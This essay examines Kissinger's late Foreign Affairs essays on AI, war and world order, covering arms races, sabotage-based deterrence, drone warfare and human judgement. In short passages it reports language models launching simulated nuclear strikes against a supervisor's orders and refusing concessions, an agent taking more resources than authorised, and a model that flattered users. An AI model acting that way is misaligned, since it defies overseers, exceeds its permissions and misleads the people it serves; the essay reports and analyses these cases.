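# Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt's late Foreign Affairs essays on AI, war and world order

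## The two essays, their authors and the books behind them

Henry Kissinger, who was US secretary of state in the 1970s, spent much of his last years writing about artificial intelligence (AI). Two of his essays on the subject appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal where American officials and scholars have long debated strategy. The first was published on 13 October 2023, less than seven weeks before he died at the age of 100, and the second in November 2024, almost a year after his death.

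The first essay, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), argued that only the United States and China could then train the most advanced AI models, and that this gave the two governments a short time to agree on limits. Kissinger and Allison wanted President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping to meet within weeks to start working on an agreement.

In the second essay, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) mostly describe dangers and possibilities. Their central claim is that if AI comes to act as a practically independent political and military force, the old balance among states will give way to something far less predictable. They qualify most of their forecasts with "could" or "might", and they set out no programme of treaties or institutions. The nearest they come to advice is a remark near the start that AI's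 objectivity should leave room for human judgement in the use of force.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, co-wrote only the 2024 essay. Readers may credit him with both because he and Allison have promoted Kissinger's ideas on AI together. When the two spoke at Harvard on 18 November 2024, they stressed the need for cooperation modelled on the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Kissinger and Allison, not Schmidt, made the detailed case for such cooperation.

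### Six terms from international relations

Readers of both essays need to know the term *balance of power*, which means an arrangement in which no state is strong enough to dominate the others. States maintain it by arming themselves and siding against any state that grows too strong. Kissinger wrote his doctoral thesis on Metternich and Castlereagh, the Austrian and British ministers who rebuilt such a balance after the Napoleonic wars, and he never lost interest in the subject.

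The *Westphalian system* is the order of sovereign territorial states, conventionally dated to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie stress how recent it is and doubt that it will suit an age of AI.

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even when nobody wants a war, because each side sees the other arming and cannot be sure why.

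*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh any gain from it. Kissinger and Allison add that a state must have the means to retaliate (capability) and its rival must believe that it would (credibility). *Mutual assured destruction*, or MAD, is the condition in which either nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. They cite a 1962 American intelligence estimate that even after a successful American first strike, the Soviet reply might have killed 62 million Americans.

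*Arms control* covers tacit or agreed limits between rivals on weapons or their use. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers agreed to limit their own missile defences, best shows how these terms connect. Limiting defences made sense because a good shield would let its owner strike first without fear of the reply, which would give the other side a reason to strike before the shield was ready. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, writes in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that such negotiations also helped give each superpower a fair degree of certainty about the other's forces and intentions.

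### The authors

Kissinger came from a German Jewish family that escaped to America in 1938. He served in the US Army during the Second World War and then taught history and government at Harvard for two decades, according to Hachette Book Group's *Henry A Kissinger*. He went on to become national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. He won the Nobel Peace Prize, but many people considered him a war criminal. The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019) reports that protesters put the words "war criminal" on a banner when he spoke about AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that year.

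Kissinger first became famous for a book about a new technology, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). He argued, in the summary of his biographer, the historian Niall Ferguson, that the threat of all-out nuclear war was not credible because the risk of Armageddon was so great (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Kissinger proposed limited nuclear war instead, fought with smaller weapons for specific political aims. The strategist Thomas Schelling and others doubted that anyone could stop such a war from escalating, and Kissinger later backed away from the argument. NATO nevertheless built the idea into its plans for defending Europe.

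Kissinger also took an early interest in computers. In the foreword to Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis*, Ferguson recounts that in January 1968 Kissinger wrote a paper for the politician Nelson Rockefeller on how computers could help officials who had more information than they could handle. After a year in the Nixon White House, he asked for a computer of his own, but the CIA turned him down.

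Graham Allison, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, is the Douglas Dillon Professor of Government at Harvard. He became known for *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, and later wrote *Destined for War* (2017), on the danger of war between a rising China and an established United States. The essay draws on both books as it moves from nuclear history to a meeting between Biden and Xi.

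Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who wrote the 2024 essay with Kissinger, come from the technology industry. Schmidt spent 14 years at Sun Microsystems and ran the software company Novell before leading Google from 2001 to 2011, according to Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 to unveil new book on AI with campus event* (2024). He stayed on as chairman of Google and then of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2018. He still has a large stake in how AI develops. In 2025 he took over the rocket maker Relativity Space and co-founded Bolt Data & Energy, which plans power plants and data centres in West Texas, according to Blum's *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (2026). Mundie was a Microsoft executive from 1992 to 2014, later serving as its chief research and strategy officer, and advised Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama on technology.

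### How Kissinger came to AI

Kissinger told this story more than once, with different dates. His first essay on the subject was *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in *The Atlantic* in June 2018. In it, Kissinger (2018) recalled a conference on transatlantic issues "three years ago". He was about to skip the session on AI, but stayed when the speaker began to describe a program that would soon challenge the champions of Go, a board game more complex than chess. At MIT in 2019, he said the conference was in 2016 and added that Schmidt had encouraged him to go to the talk. Press accounts, including Bove (2023) in *Fortune*, identify the conference as the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a private annual conference of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America.

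The evidence favours 2015. AI was on the list of topics when Bilderberg met in the Austrian Alps that year, the German broadcaster DW reported, and Kissinger and Schmidt were both guests, according to Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it’s Bilderberg time*. The list that Bilderberg Meetings (2016) issued for the next year's gathering in Dresden includes technological innovation but not AI. By June 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had also already beaten the champion Lee Sedol, so no speaker would still have been announcing the challenge.

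The two men knew each other well by then. Schmidt had invited Kissinger to Google's headquarters early in his time as chief executive, and Kissinger had told the staff there that their company was "a threat to the world's civilization". They still became close friends. Losey reports in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, citing a 2025 interview with Schmidt, that Schmidt later introduced Kissinger to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei let Kissinger try one of his company's models. Kissinger asked it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly in the present age, and by Schmidt's account the detail of the reply first showed him how powerful the technology was.

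### The two books

The 2018 essay grew into *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021), which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and the first dean of MIT's college of computing. The Computer History Museum's *What Is Real?* (2021) describes the book as being about how AI will change people's relationship with reality. Only one of its seven chapters, "Security and World Order", is mainly about strategy. The book came out a year before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field gave AI much thought.

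*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* followed on 19 November 2024. The title page of Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024), in *Genesis*, adds "with Eleanor Runde" below the three authors' names and credits Ferguson with the foreword. The book has eight chapters in three parts:

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| In the Beginning | Discovery; The Brain; Reality |
| The Four Branches | Politics; Security; Prosperity; Science |
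| The Tree of Life | Strategy |

The 2024 essay adapts this book, and chapter 5, "Security", is the clearest source. The essay warns that "an existential security dilemma awaits", where the book has "a security dilemma of existential nature awaits" (Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes the book's full sentence). Ferguson's foreword lists the book's six scenarios for how an AI race might turn out, and three of them recur in the essay almost phrase by phrase: AI companies acquire sweeping power over society, religious groupings matter more than states, and small groups arm themselves with freely available AI. The essay's last paragraph, which compares AI to the mediator in "a contentious divorce", comes from page 136, the final page of chapter 5.

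The changes between the book and the essay are small, but some affect the argument. In the book, the security dilemma arises in the "years, months, weeks, and days" before the first superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intelligent than any human. Bayesian Investor found that countdown suspicious because it suggests that superintelligence will arrive on an identifiable date. The 2024 essay omits the countdown. It also removes a qualification from the closing passage. The book presents as "our belief, and hope" the idea that some of people's worst traits will bring out some of their best, because self-interest may prepare them to accept an impartial machine. The essay drops the words about belief and hope and states the claim about worst and best traits as an unqualified prediction.

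The largest cut concerns what AI itself should do. In the pages that Losey quotes, the book predicts several superior intelligences rather than one, and suggests that these could hold each other in check better than people could. It concludes that some of the risks of AI "can be managed successfully only by AI itself". The essay keeps little of this bold position beyond a hope that machines might help negotiate peace, so anyone who reads only the magazine version will think Kissinger and Schmidt were more hesitant than they were.

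### Finishing a dead man's manuscript

It is unclear how much of the 2024 essay Kissinger wrote. Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and editing of *Genesis* and finished the last chapter in the week before he died. In the tribute that opens the book, Schmidt and Mundie write that he worked on it to the end, and that they completed what he had begun, in his name and at his request. The two statements are compatible if Kissinger left a full draft that still needed work. But both come from co-authors with a book to promote, and neither shows who wrote which passage, what changed in the months after his death, or what Runde contributed. It is also unclear who cut the chapter down to an essay.

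Ferguson tries to work out from the tone who wrote what. He attributes the optimism to Schmidt and Mundie, including the hopes expressed in the book for human symbiosis with machines, and the warnings to Kissinger. He knows Kissinger's prose better than almost anyone, and the warnings do continue the worries of the 2018 essay. But many people in the technology industry were issuing similar warnings by 2023, so Kissinger did not necessarily write the dark passages.

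One sentence in the essay is certainly Kissinger's, because it comes from the opening of his book *Diplomacy* (1994). He wrote there that every century seems to produce a country with "the power, the will, and the intellectual and moral impetus" to shape the international system. The essay quotes this but replaces "country" with "unit", which leaves room for its question of whether the next dominant power will be a state at all. Nobody has said whether Kissinger made the change himself.

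The delay also affected how current *Genesis* could be about AI. The reviewer Bayesian Investor thought the book was weakest on current systems. *Genesis* predicts phases in which machine intelligence will resemble that of animals, a description the reviewer considered plausible for the best systems of 2021 or 2022 but out of date by 2024. It also says that researchers have "lately" turned to tying a model's output to reality, a shift the reviewer dated to 2022. If Kissinger's draft was complete in November 2023, it predates OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which was the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering.

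The 2023 essay is much easier to date. Kissinger and Allison mention GPT-4, the safety pledge that seven AI companies made at the White House that July, and the summit planned for November. The 2024 essay names no AI models or AI companies, and its most recent dated example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that came to light in 2010 after damaging Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its remarks about what AI can do "for now" are therefore safest to read as describing 2022 or 2023. Its claims about how governments behave when they are frightened depend much less on the date.

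## How AI could change rivalry and war

In their 2024 essay, Kissinger and colleagues describe a race that begins because leaders believe that even a slight tactical advantage could decide a future war, and that AI might supply it. The rest of their argument depends on leaders believing this, whether or not it is true.

This claim may well be false for nuclear powers. The political scientist James Fearon makes this case in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of RAND Corporation papers about AI that could match people at most tasks. Fearon argues that such AI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, or build a perfect defense against them. The defender can use decoys and keep vital systems off computer networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the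 strike. In another of the papers, Karl Mueller explains that this might not reassure anyone, because a government that feared a disarming strike might attack first even if such a strike was technically impossible.

The essay's next step is that whoever gets superintelligence first might want above all to stop anyone else from getting it, and would probably assume its rival had the same aim. Even a state that wanted superintelligence only for its own safety would then look like a threat.

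Evidence about China's aims is mixed. Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the big American labs all name human-level AI or superintelligence as their goal, while China's top labs talk about national leadership in AI by 2030. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues mention in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. One company's roadmap does not reveal its government's intentions, though an official in Washington who already expected the worst might think it did.

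Kissinger and colleagues compare sabotage by AI to Stuxnet, which they say ruined about a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. A superintelligent AI could damage a rival's programme and hide the cause so well that the rival's scientists would look for it in the wrong places. It could also flood a country with alarming false stories until the public turned against AI.

Governments and companies might respond by publishing nothing or by publishing misleading research. The essay's precedent is from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans and British had stopped publishing papers on atomic fission and correctly concluded that the United States was building a bomb. The example is slightly awkward for the argument, since the secrecy itself revealed the project.

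Even good spies would struggle to tell who was ahead. A larger model is not always better, a lead in one skill may not carry over to another, and a breakthrough could reverse the ranking at any time. *The Age of AI* (2021) had already asked, in a passage Gardels quotes, when superiority would "cease to be meaningful in terms of performance". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted they were surprised, according to AI Frontiers.

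If nobody can measure a lead in AI, it is odd to be sure that a small one would win a war. The argument still holds because frightened leaders do not have to be consistent. Unable to trust their own intelligence reports, they would assume the worst and put speed and secrecy ahead of safety.

Companies already do some of this, according to Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. By 2025 labs were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that the labs had become better at testing, but notes that known kinds of fault still reached the public. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had also written into their policies that they might relax their safeguards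 if competitors did.

Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. If states are most likely to blunder when they cannot tell how advanced their rivals are, then fast, visible progress could be safer than slow progress that rivals cannot see clearly. Her argument depends on governments letting each other see some of their progress, but the essay predicts that a race would end this openness.

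### A race in numbers

This example, with numbers made up for illustration, shows when it makes sense for a state to race for superintelligence. States A and B each choose whether to race or hold back, and each wants as many points as possible.

| Choices | Points for A and B if racing is safe | Average points if racing brings a 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
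| A races, B holds back | 4 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 and 4 | 0 and 2 |
| Both race | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

If racing is safe, A should race whatever B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

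The last column assumes that if either state races, there is an even chance that the technology escapes control and leaves both with nothing. This halves every score in the lower three rows. If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too, scoring 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does better to race, scoring 1 instead of 0. Restraint can therefore last, but only if each state expects the other to hold back.

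Whether A does better by holding back depends on *p*, the probability that B will hold back. Holding back earns A an average of 3*p* points and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Inspections can raise *p*, and they can also reduce A's loss if B cheats. If they caught B's cheating early enough for A to save half a point, holding back would be better whenever *p* was above one third.

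If the chance of disaster is below one in four, racing alone is worth more than 3 points on average, so the prisoner's dilemma returns.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence puts states in the second kind of situation, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racing advocates' assumption that superintelligence could overpower even a nuclear state. If so, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, and its owner would have good reason to fear losing control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race could make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

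Roussel and colleagues build a fuller model in which racing carries only a 15% risk of catastrophe. Restraint can still be the better choice, because they allow a catastrophe to be far worse than defeat, while the example above treats the two as equally bad. Rivals have the strongest incentive to race when they are almost level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races for a small chance to overtake. If the winner gains less, it also takes less fear of catastrophe to make pausing attractive. The 2024 essay warns that leaders may come to believe there is "no such thing as second place". That belief amounts to assuming the largest possible prize. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check how the result changes with the assumptions.

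*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result. In its model, a state cannot make a global catastrophe less likely by waiting, so the expected damage, however great, doesn't affect its decision. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps both sides alive, and a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to start one. This model resembles the bottom two rows of the table, where A assumes that B will race. Whether fear of disaster restrains a state therefore depends largely on whether its restraint would change what the other state does.

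States may also drift into danger one decision at a time. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more points in every round. Two players who always choose it can expect 68 points over the whole game, against 59 for two who always play safe, before counting the unsafe pair's growing risk of losing everything. Once that risk passes about 13%, the safe pair can expect to do better.

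### From sabotage to deterrence

Schmidt returned to the subject of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of the strongest AI. The attacks could range from hacking to missile strikes, and if every state expected them, none would make such a bid.

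MAIM reverses the 2024 essay's scenario, in which a state that already has superintelligence sabotages those behind it. Under MAIM, the states behind sabotage the leader before it develops superintelligence, so the essay treats sabotage as a danger and MAIM uses it as a safeguard. Kissinger and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) on whether an attacker could reach its target. Kissinger and colleagues foresee supercomputers in bunkers, on the seabed and in orbit. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM partly by arguing that the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

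The main objection is that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough. In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and attack for no reason, or it might miss a new design that did lead to superintelligence. The essay makes the same point about measurement, which counts against Schmidt's later proposal. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence, by contrast, has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise finds that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat.

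Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say their approach would at least push states to talk, allow inspections and escalate in steps. They also think red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja offer one fairly definite line, the point at which AI systems carry out all the research on their successors without people. They say most forecasts put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

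The reply shows that dropping MAIM would not remove the danger, but it gives weaker evidence that MAIM would work. If a state cannot detect when a rival crosses a line, it cannot punish the violation, and it may punish a rival that never crossed the line.

The AI race may have no clear finish line, which is why Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, distrusted the countdown in *Genesis*. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions whether great powers would recognise the last threshold before it. Without a clear line, sabotage would be harder to time, but the race might also be less urgent. Katzke and Futerman note that if military power grew gradually with better AI, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, so finishing first would bring a much smaller advantage.

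### Speed, mobility and precision

Kissinger and colleagues write that for most of history, each side in a war knew roughly where the enemy was and what it could do, which helped leaders show restraint. They expect AI to make weapons faster, more mobile and more precise. Their main historical example is the fall of Constantinople. In 1452 a Hungarian engineer offered Emperor Constantine XI a giant cannon. The emperor could not pay for it and did not see why it mattered, so the engineer built a mobile version for the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed II. It took 60 oxen and 400 men to move. After 55 days, the Turks broke through city walls that had held for a thousand years. Because the gun was so hard to move, the story is an odd example of mobility and works better as a warning to rulers who dismiss new weapons.

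The modern equivalent is the drone swarm. The three men imagine fleets that fly as a single unit and can split up and regroup freely. They think conventional guns could hardly stop such a fleet, so defenders would need beams that burn out its circuits.

The war in Ukraine supports much of this, though many of the figures come from Schmidt, who invests in companies that supply Ukraine with drones. He and the defence analyst Greg Grant wrote in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that Ukrainian drones accounted for 90% of the Russian tanks and armoured vehicles destroyed. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and launched them from lorries at airbases thousands of miles from Kyiv.

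People still steered most of the small drones that changed the fighting at the front. A first-person-view drone sends live pictures to an operator, who flies it into the target, and Schmidt and Grant judged a unit's strength partly by how many skilled operators it had. In 2025 Ukraine fielded very large numbers of individual drones, but these were still some way from a fleet that organises itself.

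At the front, at least, commanders may know more about enemy positions than their predecessors did. In 2024, Schmidt and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Russian units in Ukraine were under constant observation. In the interview that Gardels published in *AI & Drones* after the war with Iran began, Schmidt predicted a new no-man's-land where sensors and drones could strike anything that moved.

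The war with Iran is a better test of the claim about defence. Schmidt told Gardels that Iran fired cheap one-way drones in waves, and that the United States and the Gulf states used expensive missile systems to stop them. Conventional weapons can evidently bring down drones, but the defender may run out of weapons or money. Schmidt asks readers to suppose that the defenders intercepted 97% of Iran's drones and missiles over the Strait of Hormuz. The other 3% could still sink a tanker, and then insurers would raise their prices and ships would go elsewhere. He also says that Russia aims to build 1,000 Shahed attack drones a day, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors the previous year.

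The essay's claim that war will become mainly a matter of judging an enemy's intentions rests on the idea that once machines can hit anything, only will and restraint limit the damage, as with nuclear weapons. In Ukraine and Iran, however, the number of drones and interceptors each side could make has mattered enormously, and Schmidt himself concludes that America needs more industrial capacity. The claim also fits badly with the race argument, in which governments cannot work out what their rivals are capable of.

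### People and data centres as targets

Kissinger and colleagues suggest that people may not be the main targets in an AI-enabled war. Machines would fight machines, and a side would surrender when it could no longer protect its technology. Bayesian Investor thought this was one of the few clear and novel ideas in *Genesis*, and explained that an enemy has less reason to attack people who no longer affect the outcome.

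So far Ukraine has shown the opposite. Schmidt and Grant attributed 80% of Russian casualties to Ukrainian drones in 2025, and Schmidt told Gardels that drone units caused 96% of them in March 2026. He gave no source for the second figure, which deserves caution given his investments. These percentages measure only the share of casualties caused by drones, not whether the war has become more or less deadly. But whatever the exact share, drones are killing and wounding people. Because drones depend on their operators, those operators have also become more valuable targets. According to Schmidt, the drone operator is now the most valuable target on the battlefield, and Ukrainians prize killing a Russian operator even more than destroying a tank.

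That could change if operators left the front. Schmidt expects future armies to send robots in first and people last, and he says jamming already favours drones that can finish an attack after losing contact. That would be a fairer test of the essay's forecast, although an enemy might look for the operators further back.

The idea that data centres will become targets looks stronger. MAIM depends on states being able to attack them, and Schmidt now says that those used to train AI might look like targets in their own right. He also lists a data centre, a tanker and an oil terminal as things that could be hit by the 3% of an Iranian attack that gets through, but he doesn't name a particular strike. Such an attack would be economic pressure in a war about other things, whereas the essay describes a more distant conflict in which the computers themselves provoke the attack.

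### What would make a machine stop

Wars have often ended when one side could no longer bear the pain. Kissinger and colleagues wonder what would restrain a machine that feels none. They write that a chess program that had never learned how the game ends "could play to the very last pawn". This example illustrates a missing instruction more than a missing feeling. Ordinary chess programs feel no pain either, but they stop at checkmate because their programmers gave them the rules. War is a harder problem because it has no agreed equivalent of checkmate, and a jammed drone may never receive the order to stop.

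The wars in Ukraine and Iran cannot show whether a machine without fear or hatred would be restrained in war, because people have commanded the forces in both and could feel the losses. The closest evidence comes from simulations that Fujimoto and Benz (2026) review in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In a 2024 experiment, five language models played the leaders of rival nations, and all of them escalated early on. They chose peaceful actions more often than aggressive ones, but most occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found cases in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. These games had no real victims and the models are now old, but the results still count against the hope that such machines would naturally show restraint.

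Kissinger and Schmidt had approached this danger more practically in *The Age of AI*. *Newsweek* published an excerpt on war from the book as *Machines Don't Blink* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021). Its subtitle refers to military brinkmanship, the tactic of pushing a crisis towards disaster so that the other side backs down. The tactic relies on fear, which a machine may not have. In the passages that Gardels quotes from the book, the three men wanted rivals to agree on ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis, and to keep AI that works faster than people from taking irreversible strategic steps. They also thought total victory was an obsolete aim, because states would be fighting over the networks that their own societies run on. The 2024 essay returns to the problem of stopping but leaves out the proposal to slow decisions down.

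## What becomes of human judgement and of the state

Slowing a decision down only helps if people have something to add. Kissinger had feared since 2018 that people would stop believing they did. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, he recalled that the printing press had helped reason replace religion as people's main guide to the world. He thought AI might now displace reason, because it can reach good answers in ways nobody can follow.

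Kissinger's best example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess and studied no human games. After playing against itself for a few hours, it reached a level that had taken people 1,500 years to reach, and it played in a style new to the game. He worried that people would get used to taking such results on trust and would lose the ability to think for themselves.

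Kissinger went too far when he wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives". Later in the same essay he describes Go programs whose only purpose is to win. People had chosen that purpose for them, and only the way they won was surprising. The philosopher Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, found it ironic that in Kissinger's account a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought overtakes the philosophy it came from.

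*The Age of AI*, by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, added a more useful discovery, a new antibiotic called halicin. An AI program at MIT had found it by picking out patterns in data, as Kissinger and colleagues told *Newsweek* readers. The political scientist Nye (2021) read the book as warning that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason.

Halicin is a more reassuring example than it first appears, because researchers could test the drug on bacteria without knowing why the program had picked it. Anyone can likewise check who won a game of chess. A president who follows a machine's advice in a crisis can't test it this way, because nobody can see what the other choice would have led to. Kissinger's worry therefore applies most strongly to his own field, diplomacy and war.

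### More like them, or more like us

*Genesis* frames the worry as a question about design: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt say that answering it is "our first and most necessary task".

Schmidt and Mundie described two ways to respond to AI in a TIME article soon after the 2024 US election. People could try to keep up with AI by altering their own biology, which they think carries ethical and evolutionary risks. If people can't or won't do that, they argue, people must make AI more like themselves while they still can, by teaching it human values, including the unwritten norms that laws depend on. But they also expect AI agents to coordinate in ways people cannot understand, so people would "almost certainly have to rely on AI itself to control AI". They don't explain how people who cannot understand the agents would check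 the AI that controls those agents.

The book says people should protect their dignity, which it ties to being born and dying, feeling fear and insecurity, and having good and evil inclinations of their own. AI has none of these traits, so the three men would treat it philosophically "like literary characters". This partly solves the problem Kissinger raised in 2018, that a machine that reasons better than people threatens human worth if that worth depends on reasoning well. A cleverer machine doesn't make people less mortal or less responsible for their choices. But this definition of dignity also makes the option of altering human biology less attractive, because people who engineered away their weaknesses might lose some of the dignity they were trying to protect.

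In 2018 Kissinger had mostly feared that people would stop understanding their machines. By late 2025 Schmidt feared a more practical danger, that people would be unable to stop the machines. *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, which marked two years since Kissinger's death, quoted his view that AI's rapid advance could be "as consequential as the advent of nuclear weapons—but even less predictable". It described three developments that make each other more dangerous: models that reason step by step, agents that carry out plans, and open-weights models that anyone can download and modify. In one example, a business owner leaves an agent running overnight to improve a supply chain, and by morning it has taken far more of the company's resources than the owner authorised. Schmidt, who is an investor in Anthropic, also cited a real cyberattack in which the attackers used Anthropic's coding agent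 with very little human involvement.

### The reception of *Genesis*

Reviewers liked the book's ambition more than its precision. The New York Journal of Books praised it for asking the big questions but thought it sometimes strayed into "techno-theological territory". It also thought that events might already have overtaken some of the book's scenarios and that deference to Kissinger had made it less critical. Kirkus Reviews found "astute if often oddball insights", including a long discussion of what people would do with a life of leisure. It also drew out the political point that people may resent giving up their free will to a machine that always chooses correctly, but autocrats may like the idea.

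The complaint about vagueness is fair. One passage in the book raises the question of whether networks of AIs would work in ways that confound people's ability to judge them, and whether this would lead to a "cycle of passivity". It doesn't specify which decisions people would stop making or how anyone would notice. The book's dated account of current AI, which McCluskey criticised, makes such passages harder to connect to real systems.

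The best defence of this work is that its question about passivity has dated less than the technology it describes. Researchers now run experiments on how readily people defer to machines, and militaries have started to write rules about it. In a favourable review, *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, Coleman, a retired US Navy officer, valued *Genesis* for bringing AI into foreign policy. The book also refers to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence, without attacking them. Because Kissinger was a former secretary of state, this may have led some officials to take those dangers more seriously.

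### An adviser without fear

In the 2024 essay, Kissinger and his colleagues see a possible benefit in the inhuman qualities that worried Kissinger. Because AI is "immune to fear and favor", they argue, it could bring a new objectivity to strategy. They hope it might find solutions that suit the whole world, look further ahead than politicians do and help negotiate peace. But they insist on preserving human subjectivity, which they call essential for the responsible use of force.

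They never say why it is essential. One reason might be that a person, unlike a machine, can answer for a decision to kill. Another is suggested elsewhere in the essay, where they write that awareness of one's own shortcomings has restrained people in war. If so, the fear that distorts a leader's judgement is also a useful restraint, and an adviser without fear lacks it.

The essay describes two crises that could follow if such an adviser succeeds. People might trust it too much and then find it hard to admit how much power they had given away. They might also lose confidence in themselves. If a machine made peace where people had failed for centuries, people would learn that peace had been possible all along, which would be "crushing to human pride".

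The second crisis rests on the assumption that wars happen because nobody has thought of the right deal, when often the deal is obvious and neither side trusts the other to keep it. A clever mediator can't do much about that without some power to enforce the terms. The essay's comparison with a divorce is weak for the same reason, since a court can enforce a divorce settlement. A Chinese government would also have little reason to regard a mediator built in California as impartial.

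An AI adviser with no feelings can still be biased. A language model learns from human writing, and its developers then train it further, so it can pick up people's prejudices.

### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a simulation that bears on whether AI models would behave more calmly than people. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

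| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war was rare. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when simulated accidents escalated moves already near the top of the scale. Gemini's only all-out war was a deliberate choice.

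Kissinger and colleagues had imagined that machines might settle a dispute by dividing territory instead of fighting. Payne's models never did so, and in 329 turns none of them chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however small. When one side made a nuclear move, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

The models also gave very human reasons. The essay describes machines as lacking, for now, any conception of triumph or honour, but Claude, playing a declining power, justified nuclear threats by writing "I cannot afford to appear weak". A model can repeat what frightened and proud leaders have said, whether or not it feels anything. Payne assigned the roles and described the leaders' temperaments, so some of this is role-play. A government that asked a model to think like its enemy would also be asking it to play a role.

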